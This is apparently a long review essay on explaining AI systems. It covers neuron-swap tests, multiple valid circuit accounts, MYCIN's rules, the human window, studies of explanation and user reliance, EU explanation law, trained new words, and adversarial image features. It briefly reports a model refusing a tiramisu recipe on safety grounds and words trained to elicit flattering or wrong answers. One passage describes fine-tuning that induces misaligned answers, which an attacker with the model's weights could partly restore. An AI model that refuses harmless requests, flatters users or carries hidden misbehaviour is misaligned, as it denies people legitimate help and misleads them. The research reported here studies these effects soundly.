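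The adding network shows why this can be necessary. Suppose one of its neurons holds 2S + c and another holds S − 2c. On the input (1, 2, 3) they hold 9 and −3, and on (4, 5, 6) they hold 24 and −3. If we copy the first neuron's value from the second run into the first run, both neurons match the second run, and the output is 15. Neither neuron holds S on its own, but twice the first plus the second, divided by five, always equals S. If we change that combination from 3 to 9 and leave c at 3, the neurons become 21 and 3, and the output is 12, as the claim predicts.

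Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, swapped the activity of individual neurons in ordinary language models. The models answered questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it had been on a simpler question, whose answer was the intermediate fact (France, in this example). In Qwen3-1.7B, this made the intermediate answer score higher than the correct one in 10 of 11 cases, and the model's written answer began with the intermediate one in 9 of the 11. Swapping the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect. Two other small models gave similar results, in 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 cases.

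These results are good evidence that the chosen neurons influence the answer, but weaker evidence that they represent France. Copying the same neurons' values from a question about something else also typically removed 85% to 92% of the correct answer's lead. Yavuz therefore attributes part of the effect to plain disruption. A full swap test of the two-step account would also insert a different country, such as Italy, and check whether the model answered "Rome".

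### The case for looking for mechanisms

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies to AI an account of mechanistic explanation that philosophers of science had already argued for in biology and neuroscience. To explain a system this way, researchers break its behaviour into simpler operations (decomposition) and assign each operation to a part (localisation). They may then recompose the parts into a working model to see whether they produce the behaviour.

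Rabiza argues that deep neural networks suit this strategy because they contain parts that affect one another in regular ways, even though engineers did not design most of those parts. The parts might be layers, groups of connected neurons or patterns of activity rather than single neurons, which often mean little on their own. The explanation also need not reach the lowest level, since scientists in every field stop at components they regard as unproblematic. In Ashby's example, an engineer designing a bridge treats a girder as one thing and ignores its atoms.

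One of Rabiza's examples is work OpenAI published in 2021 on a group of neurons that detect curves in an image classifier. The researchers set out to describe the group's method in terms a person could follow, then build a new network from scratch that used the same method. Lillicrap and Kording had proposed a similar test, in which programmers use an explanation to write a network without training it.

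A description that is true to the mechanism is expected to improve prediction and control. A description of inputs and outputs can summarise what a model has done, but someone who knows what each part does can predict what will happen if one fails. But this assumes that we can tell a correct decomposition of the model from an incorrect one.

### Several accounts pass the same test

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A machine can compute this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and then that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "1 and 0" and "0 and 1".

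The researchers chose two such methods and searched for every way of matching their steps to groups of neurons. They found 159 matches that passed every swap, including some for each method. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with circuits, which are parts of the network that still give every right answer when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits, and on average each could be consistently read as a series of logical steps in more than 500 ways.

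This looks like the situation McCarthy compared to a very short cipher. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from slight noise, so there is little evidence to separate one account from another. Some results support this diagnosis. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of acceptable accounts fell, at least up to four functions. But the number rose steeply with network size. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the typical number of readings found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of matches found by starting from methods rose from 8 to 3,700.

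*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists in larger language models, with up to 1.4 billion weights. In these models, though, the different circuits do the same job and can replace one another, so the disagreement is more about where the computation happens than how it works. Yavuz found something similar by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer. In 3 of the 10 cases where the full group changed Qwen3-1.7B's answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This also happened in 7 of 10 cases and 7 of 8 cases in the other two models.

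If two sets of neurons can each do a job, it is correct to say so, because the machine has redundant parts. The mistake is to claim that one set is *the* mechanism. It is harder to accept two accounts that give different methods for the same part of the machine. Ashby's answer, that observers may legitimately simplify one machine in different ways, applies when they ask different questions or work at different levels. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the question and the level, and still found accounts that disagreed about the steps between input and output.

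### When the translation does the work

The rotation that helped with the same-or-different task is a fairly modest translation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any translation at all. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the translation and under a few conditions, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task the network performs.

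The main condition is that each layer has a different activation for every input. A translation could then use a complete table of inputs and their activations to identify the input from an activation and calculate the value the algorithm should have at that point. After a swap, it could pick an activation that makes the network produce the required output. The network would pass every test, but only because the translation was carrying out the algorithm. The other conditions are that every output is reachable from every layer, that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's steps, that its possible inputs can be listed, and that it gets the task right.

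The result held in experiments even without that last condition. The test sentences were of the form "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The supposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks one. Language models whose weights were still random matched this algorithm in 100% of swaps when the translation was flexible enough. These models could not do the task and had not learned any method for the translation to find.

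Searle made the same complaint when he argued that the molecules in a wall could be described as running a word processor, and Geiger and colleagues present the theorem as a stronger version of his argument. Earlier versions seemed to depend on ignoring cause and effect. Here the swaps are real changes that have effects, yet almost any account still passes.

Researchers cannot always find the perfect translation that should exist according to the theorem. In the same-or-different task, Sutter and colleagues tried to match the network to an algorithm that only copies the first object and compares everything later. The score stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. They suspect that their translating program was too small to learn the translation.

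### Ruling out bad accounts

The simplest remedy is to restrict the translation. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which add up neurons' activities in fixed proportions, as in the rotation of the adding network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses only linear maps because, as Sutter and colleagues identified, passing the test is weaker evidence when the map is more flexible. The results on names give this choice some support, because the linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's own ability and came close to perfect only once the model had finished training. But the maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may supply part of the answer.

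The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly, which may not always be true. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences store the symbols in a way that no linear map can separate. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a clear case of a trained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is some reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in return for a better score.

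Another remedy is to test an account on cases that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible translation on new names, the score dropped, as we should expect from something that works like a table. Geiger and colleagues make such tests the centre of their reply to the theorem. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some translation can match to it, but they deny that every such match is an explanation. An account of a network should also predict what the network will do with new material. In the same way, if a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by the three-step method, we expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. Geiger and colleagues cite research on models that are asked whether a price lies within a range. Knowing how a model represents the relevant variables helped to predict its answers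 when the question took a new form, such as a price in Turkish lira.

Better comparisons can also expose a misleading result. Researchers usually compare a group of neurons with a random group, but Yavuz found that this is not enough. In a separate experiment, a small model chose between two cities when asked for a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. The selected neurons also mattered when Yavuz reworded the questions or used new ones. But replacing their activity with that from a question about another country changed nothing, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The neurons supplied a steady signal that the model needed, much as the resistor in Gregory's radio did, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital.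 Comparing activity across questions takes little extra work, and so does testing every subset of a small group.

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they doubted that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states, or to give a causal reason for leaving some out, and judging it by several criteria at once. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even perfect agreement between a description and the network under every change does not tell us where in the network each variable is. To learn that, we have to require separate variables to correspond to separate parts of the network.

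Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results, and physicists use whichever is convenient. An engineer who only wants to stop a model from giving a certain answer can likewise use any explanation that reliably shows how. A unique explanation matters more for predicting behaviour in untested situations, where explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree.

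A less accurate description is sometimes the best one. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the three-step method except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. We could write that exception into the algorithm and match the network perfectly, but then the network would be following its algorithm correctly even on that pair. The simpler description is wrong about the pair, but it lets us say that the network gave the wrong answer because it wrongly treated two different objects as the same.

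## What makes a description understandable to the person who reads it?

A few short English sentences can describe a machine faithfully and still be of no use to their reader. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN, a program that helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose antibiotics. It was an expert system, meaning it reasoned from rules that specialists had supplied. These rules were if-then statements, and MYCIN could print the ones it was using. The printed rules were a faithful account of its reasoning, since MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying them.

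### Reciting a rule

William Clancey tried to reuse MYCIN's rules in a program for teaching medical students, and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he showed why the printed rules explained so little.

In one consultation, MYCIN displays the question of whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are weak. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produces a rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received steroids. A third produces the rule that needs the answer about steroids: if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking them, the cause may be *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria. Each time, the program looks up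 which rule needs the answer and what that rule would conclude. The doctor still can't tell why steroids should point to *E. coli*. The reason is that steroids weaken the immune system, which leaves the patient open to bacteria that normally live in the body.

Another of MYCIN's rules was that doctors should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why this rule was hard to understand. He knew what every word meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The rule is correct because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained none of these steps, and it could work without them because they are the same for every child.

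Students who looked for a medical reason behind MYCIN's behaviour could also find one that wasn't there. The program tried the rules for a given question in the order in which people had entered them, so a question about alcoholism might come before one about steroids for no medical reason. Some conditions in the rules were there only for convenience. For example, one rule applied if the patient was an alcoholic and over 17, and the age condition was there to stop the program from displaying questions about children's drinking.

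An explanation can be made easier to understand without becoming a more faithful account of what a program did. MYCIN advised against tetracycline for a seven-year-old because it had a rule against giving the drug to children that young. That fully explains the program's output, but a student wants to know why the advice is good. The reason is that tetracycline can stain developing teeth, which played no part in MYCIN's reasoning. Clancey found that doctors who followed such rules often could not explain why a rule was correct either, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously followed.

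Clancey thought an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already know. One rule linked a low white blood cell count to *E. coli* and two other bacteria. A teacher can explain this by pointing out that a low count is a form of weakened immunity, which lets bacteria already in the body cause infections, and that these three are bacteria of that kind. This explains the rule through a more general idea rather than through chemistry. How much more detail a reader needs depends on what they know and what they want the explanation for. Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 rules about bacterial meningitis in this way, by restating each as a step in the usual course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholism lets bacteria from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences.

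A satisfying explanation can also be false. Medical students used to remember that low sugar in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by picturing the bacteria eating the sugar. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it still leads students to the right diagnosis, much as the valve theory of the thermostat leads people to the right conclusion about fuel.

By 1993, Clancey no longer saw a justification as an objective record of why a rule is true, and thought it should record what had been wrong with the previous version of the rule. He also wished he had given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find patients it would get wrong, which is a better test of understanding than whether they found its explanations satisfying.

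### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI research, thought that some programs were impossible for people to understand, however well they were presented. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) gives the example of a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories demonstrated in 1977. It played only one ending, king and queen against king and rook, which the side with the queen should nearly always win. Thompson had used a computer to work out the best move in each of about four million positions and store the results in a table. Two International Masters played the side with the queen and repeatedly failed to beat the program. Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, but the program, defending with the rook, did so again and again. The masters wanted to know its strategy, but the only explanation was that it looked up its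 moves in the table.

A program can also go to the opposite extreme, storing almost nothing and calculating everything. It could print its whole calculation on request, but this might include a million positions. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once and, by Michie and Johnston's estimate, make about 18 simple mental distinctions a second. They called the narrow range of programs between these extremes the "human window". A program in this range uses about as much calculation and stored information as a person could. They did not think a friendlier display would help people understand a program outside this range, and compared adding one to giving people in Dover telescopes to see the Eiffel Tower.

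Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, describe the window as the overlap between programs people can understand and programs people can use. The bare rules of chess fall outside it because people can check that the rules are correct but can't use them to search through every line of play. A table of moves is also outside, since people can look up a move as easily as a telephone number but can't see how it helps to win. A program inside the window might break the ending into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only a few moves ahead in each.

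Michie and Johnston considered MYCIN understandable because it could answer questions about how it had reached a conclusion. By Clancey's standard they were too generous. Anyone can carry out the tetracycline rule, like a single line of Thompson's table, without being able to see the reason for it. A program must be small enough to follow if people are to understand it, but someone must also supply the ideas that connect its rules to their purpose.

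Michie worried most about people who have to supervise machines. In 1975 a Dutch steel company installed a highly automated rolling mill, and its output fell. The operators could not make sense of what the computer was doing. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators were tempted to take over when it was working well, and once they had learned not to, they failed to step in when it needed help. The new design also enclosed the steel, so the operators could not see what they were rolling, which weakens the case as evidence about programs. By contrast, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, faced so many alarms, readings and printouts that they could not work out what was wrong.

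Michie and Johnston concluded that engineers must give up some performance to make programs understandable. Van Emden and Vellino are more hopeful. They argue that relying too heavily on stored answers wastes memory and relying too heavily on calculation wastes computing power, so the most efficient program for a task should be close to what people can understand. But they concede that even the cheapest computer on sale can hold the whole lookup table for this chess ending, so programmers have no financial reason to write the understandable version.

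### Do people learn from a machine's rules?

Michie also turned this idea into a standard for programs that learn from examples. He called machine learning "weak" if the program gets better with more data, "strong" if it can also state explicitly what it has learned, and "ultra-strong" if people who are given that statement get better at the task themselves. Testing for ultra-strong learning means measuring what people can do after reading a rule, rather than relying on an opinion about how clear it looks.

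Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, using a program that writes its rules in logic. Volunteers could not work out a relation from examples, but could apply it correctly once they had the program's definition. In a separate experiment, people's understanding depended partly on how complex the rules were and partly on whether the concepts in them had meaningful names. A program might use "p1" where a person would write "parent". The main result shows that some ideas are hard to discover but easy to use. It is less clear how well the volunteers understood the definition, since a person can apply a rule correctly without seeing why it works, as with the chess table.

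Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether such rules can also make people perform worse. They taught people strategies for noughts and crosses, and in three early trials found no consistent effect. Adults already knew the game too well to improve much, and the explanations overwhelmed a group of schoolchildren. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which a player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses exactly, but few people would notice.

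Each player first chose moves in 15 positions, five winnable in one move, five in two and five in three. They then practised on nine examples and learned which moves were right. Half of the players also received explanations, in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned. Everyone then took a second test on rotated and reflected versions of the first 15 positions. The main comparison used 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose scores on the first test were neither very high nor very low.

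The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one. To win in three, a player should create exactly one pair and still be able to reach a two-pair position after the opponent blocks it.

In positions that could be won in two moves, people who had seen the explanations did better than those who had only practised (p = 0.028, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). With three-move wins they did significantly worse (p = 0.005), and with one-move wins there was no clear difference. Making three comparisons raises the chance of getting at least one low p by luck, so a strict correction would require a p below about 0.017. Only the three-move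 result, where the explanations did harm, meets that threshold. The same experiment with students in Bamberg was too small to help, because only nine were left after dropouts and exclusions, two of them in the group without explanations.

Ai and colleagues account for this with a numerical version of the human window. They assume that people learn a rule by searching through the possible rules of that size, and that they can search only so many. If a rule has n clauses, each built on one of m patterns from p basic concepts, with at most j conditions in each clause, the number of possible rules is

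B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

The Island Game had four patterns, two concepts and at most two conditions, so each clause could take 4 × 2³, or 32, forms. A rule with four clauses is one of 32⁴ possibilities, or about a million. The seven-clause strategy for winning in three moves is one of about 34 billion. The researchers estimated that the online group could take in about two clauses and the students about four, based on how well participants could describe their own strategies in writing. People who take in only part of a seven-clause rule may do worse than if they had been left to think for themselves.

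They also propose that a rule helps only if using it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. For example, the rule for winning in one move is to look for a winning move, which players would do anyway.

Both proposals fit the results, but the researchers estimated the limit of two to four clauses in the same study they used to confirm it. A better test would be to predict which rules will do harm in a new game. The practical lesson doesn't depend on the formula. The harmful explanation was correct and came from the same program as the helpful one, so checking its accuracy or its source would not have revealed the harm.

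### What people ask for when they ask why

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that some decisions of advanced AI cannot be explained in a way that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. The paper's example is a neural network that decides on loans using 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100 facts and their weights would be accurate but useless. An explanation that named only the two most important facts would be clear, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also counted and might have changed the decision.

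There is good reason not to expect a short and complete account of a large network, but people seldom ask for a complete account of anything. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) gives the example of a boy who has eaten his brother's dessert. When his mother asks why, "because I was hungry" may be true, but it doesn't answer her, because she wants to know why he didn't leave his brother's share alone. "Because he stole a sausage from me first" at least addresses that.

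Sarkar draws on a review of research in philosophy and psychology by the computer scientist Tim Miller. Miller found that people explain why one thing happened instead of another. They pick a few of the many causes, and their choice is biased. They find causes more helpful than statistics, and they adapt the explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

A contrast can be short and still exactly true. Suppose the lender's program approves anyone who scores at least 600, and one applicant scores 585. The lender reruns the program with the applicant's monthly income raised by €200 and everything else unchanged, and the score is 600. "You would have got the loan if you had earned €200 more a month" is then correct for this applicant, even though it leaves out 99 of the 100 facts. It avoids Yampolskiy's dilemma because it describes only a change that would have led to approval,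 not how the program calculates the score.

The disadvantage is that many such statements may be true at once. Perhaps the applicant would also have got the loan with a different address, and the lender would prefer not to mention it. Sarkar argues that no explanation is neutral, since someone always chooses what to put in it. Doran and colleagues point out the risk of providing only the materials for an explanation, such as a list of objects a system has recognised in a picture. Readers then supply the reasoning themselves, and people with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently.

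When someone does something on purpose, people usually want to know their reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires that led to the action. "She opened the window because she wanted some air" gives a reason, while "he shivered because it was cold" gives only a cause. The psychologist Bertram Malle developed this distinction, and Maartje de Graaf and Malle have argued that robots and other autonomous systems should explain their actions in the same way, because people will treat those actions as intentional.

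People seem to explain robots' behaviour much as they explain each other's. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 participants pictures and descriptions of eight actions, performed either by a person or by a humanoid robot. The participants rated how intentional each action was and how plausible they found seven types of explanation. Their judgements of the robot and the person were very similar, but differed in how plausible goals and dispositions seemed as explanations. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, De Graaf and Malle (2019) had participants give their own explanations. The participants used the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, including ones that imply intention, but at somewhat different rates.

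This evidence about readers suggests that people will find an explanation in terms of goals easy to follow, whether or not it is true of the robot. Describing a robot's movements in ordinary verbs may also suggest an intention before anyone asks for an explanation.

### Does an explanation help people to catch mistakes?

A person who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do and notice when it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that people can have one of these abilities without the other. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see how the formula combined these facts, and others saw only the result.

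Participants who could see a formula that used two facts were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow that output more closely, and participants who could see the formula were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them. The control room at Three Mile Island had a similar problem on a larger scale, but almost anyone could work out this formula by hand.

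Chatbots write fluent arguments to support their answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a chatbot's help. Explanations made people rely more on the chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Explanations seem to have helped people catch errors mainly when they included something to check, such as a source to look up or two statements to compare.

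*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. People's confidence became a better guide to accuracy when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence.

Human-like wording does not always make people trust a machine's answers more. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 Americans answers from a simulated chatbot. People who could hear the answers as well as read them thought of the system as more human and rated its information as more accurate, even though the information was the same. The pronoun had a much less consistent effect. When the chatbot called itself "I" rather than "the system", people rated its information as more accurate and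 less risky to rely on, but only on one of the topics.

In another experiment, human-like wording *reduced* misplaced trust. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and, in most cases, answers from a fictional AI search engine. When an answer began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The researchers attributed the improvement to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though people still accepted some.

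When a system says "I'm not sure", it is describing itself in mental terms. The phrase helps readers if it appears mostly with answers that are likely to be wrong, but a system that uses it at random or never uses it misleads them. It is therefore important to check how well the wording matches the system's accuracy. Developers can measure this without first deciding whether the system has doubts as a person does.

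### What the law requires

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) what counts as an intelligible explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed the customer's finances as too weak. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and the customer wanted to know what that entitled them to.

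The court ruled that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that standard. The customer has to be able to understand the decision well enough to challenge it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

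That suggestion is the kind of contrast that Miller found people use with one another. The ruling also requires both qualities that an explanation needs. The account must be faithful ("actually applied"), and the customer must be able to follow it ("concise and intelligible"). A contrast clearly meets the second requirement but less clearly meets the first, because the agency could truthfully report that a higher income would have changed the result without revealing the principle by which income counts.

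An expert may need a formula to check the agency's account, even if the formula is useless to the customer. The ruling partly allows for this. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A national law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

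Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a right to explanation for decisions that rely on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. People can ask the organisation that made such a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if it seriously affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection rule in the Austrian case, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can also apply when an official or manager makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

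The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date this right would take effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for these high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. It would also postpone developers' duty to make such systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. An employer could therefore have to give a rejected applicant an explanation before the developer has to give the employer the information needed for it.

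## Do human concepts match what a neural network computes?

A lender can explain a decision by an applicant's income because income is an input to its program. A network that works on pixels or text forms its own intermediate quantities during training, and people may not have words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, even where they seem to share one, such as positive sentiment or good code. They conclude that we need new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts we want to learn and human concepts we want to teach machines.

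### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues describe two overlapping sets, M for machine concepts and H for human ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game whose 37th move astonished experts. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move reflected a general pattern that people still have not identified, which would put the pattern in M but not in H.

A familiar word can hide a difference between the human concept and what the network computes. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether text was favourable, and named it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a small M beside it, as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet worked out. This is good advice for researchers tempted to stop at the first label that fits, but the right label needn't be a new word,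 since Cammarata's detector of pointy objects got its better label in plain English.

An obvious objection is that existing language can describe anything, if necessary at length. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to combine, since someone who had to describe a house every time could never form the word "houseboat". The title of their paper is therefore too strong, because they now claim only that understanding AI without new words would be slow and awkward, which is still a serious drawback.

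Another objection is that the gap between human concepts and a network's computations will close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen it. Better performance doesn't necessarily widen the gap, though, because a machine can outplay people by calculating faster with familiar ideas, as the early chess programs did.

### Training a new word into a model

A language model first converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a word, Hewitt and colleagues give the model one new embedding and leave all existing weights unchanged. They put the new word into ordinary prompts, pair each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and adjust only the new embedding until the model is more likely to give the better answers. The model's output for prompts without the new word stays exactly the same.

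Let Δc be the change since the start of training in the logarithm of the better answer's probability, and Δr the same change for the worse answer. Training minimises

L = −ln σ(β(Δc − Δr)) − ln σ(βΔc)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β is a constant. The first term shrinks as the better answer gains on the worse one. On its own, it would also shrink if both answers became less likely and the worse one fell further. This happened in early experiments, and the model's text degenerated. The second term prevents it by rewarding an increase in the better answer's own probability.

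In one experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". The small language model Gemma 2B never met the limits with the English word, and met them much more often with the new one. However, a response could meet the limits and still be poor. One tiramisu recipe reached the target partly by adding tips, including a mistaken warning that without enough espresso the coffee would not be strong enough to set.

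Hewitt and colleagues trained another new word to make answers more varied. They had a stronger model answer each question several times, differently each time, and trained the word to favour each new answer over the one before. They tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within n guesses with probability 1 − (8/9)ⁿ, which is 69% for 10 guesses. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. With the word, its guesses varied much more and its chance rose steeply.

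Both words teach a human concept to a machine. To teach a machine's concept to people, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own answers from 1 to 5 and trained a new word to represent the answers it rated highly. When asked for answers that were "extremely" what the word described, Gemma gave effusive ones, with an average rating of 3.8. Answers to requests for the opposite averaged 3.2, and in one of them Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. This is a discovery about what Gemma rates as bad, but it can be described in plain English without the new word.

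In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as flattering, wrong or single-sentence answers. On average, the words moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples, although the word for long answers moved it only 36% of the way. They also asked the model what its new words meant. It described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", though they had not trained it on a definition. To check such descriptions, they put them into the prompt in place of the new word. Longer descriptions, which a second model had compiled from many replies, moved the model 83% of the way on average.

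Some of the model's synonyms were odd. It gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers, and asking for "a lack answer" cut its replies from about 43 sentences to 16. The request also worked on a different Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, but a person asked for a "lack answer" might also say very little. Confirming the label would require testing the request on people.

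Their best candidate for a concept without an English name was "more probable according to Gemini", a stronger model. We can define this property but can't recognise it by reading. The trained word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. For short answers, the examples did better, with 92% compared with 74%.

A new word may add little where English already has a suitable phrase. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that a plain instruction worked about as well as a new word for getting short answers, and better for getting answers suited to children (86% for the instruction, 69% for the new word). Using both new words at once reduced the child-friendliness score to 23%, which suggests that such words may not combine as "house"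 and "boat" do. *Concept Tokens* (2026) suggests that a new word mostly calls up what a model has already learned. A word trained on the Eiffel Tower worked well, but one trained on a fictional tower in Montevideo conveyed only the general idea of a landmark, and the model made up details.

A newly trained word can also help developers limit the effects of bad training data. Training a model on reckless advice about extreme sports can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Developers can limit this by putting an instruction that asks for reckless advice before each bad example, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction, but then any user can bring the behaviour back by typing the instruction. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) used a newly trained word as the instruction and deleted it before release so that nobody could type it. In one model,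 typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after an earlier version of the method and 0.1% of the time after theirs. The method failed on flattery and harassment. It also hides the behaviour without removing it, and in some models an attacker with access to the weights could bring part of it back. The new word gives developers control, but it labels a trait that English already describes well.

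### Image features that people cannot see

By 2019, researchers knew that changing an image's pixels very slightly could make a classifier label a dog as a cat, though people saw no difference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, published that year by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, gave evidence of a mismatch between human concepts and what classifiers compute. It proposed that the classifier was responding to real patterns that people don't notice, whereas many researchers had treated the mislabelling as a malfunction.

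Suppose y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and f(x) is the value of a feature of image x. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to every image. A useful feature that is not robust helps classify ordinary photographs but stops helping when an opponent changes them in this way.

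To show that classifiers use such features, the researchers altered images very slightly so that an existing network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the network's answer. A photograph that people would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It classified about 63% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories. In a stricter version, all the dogs, for example, got the same wrong label, so anything visibly dog-like pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on these images still scored about 44%, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for real photographs.

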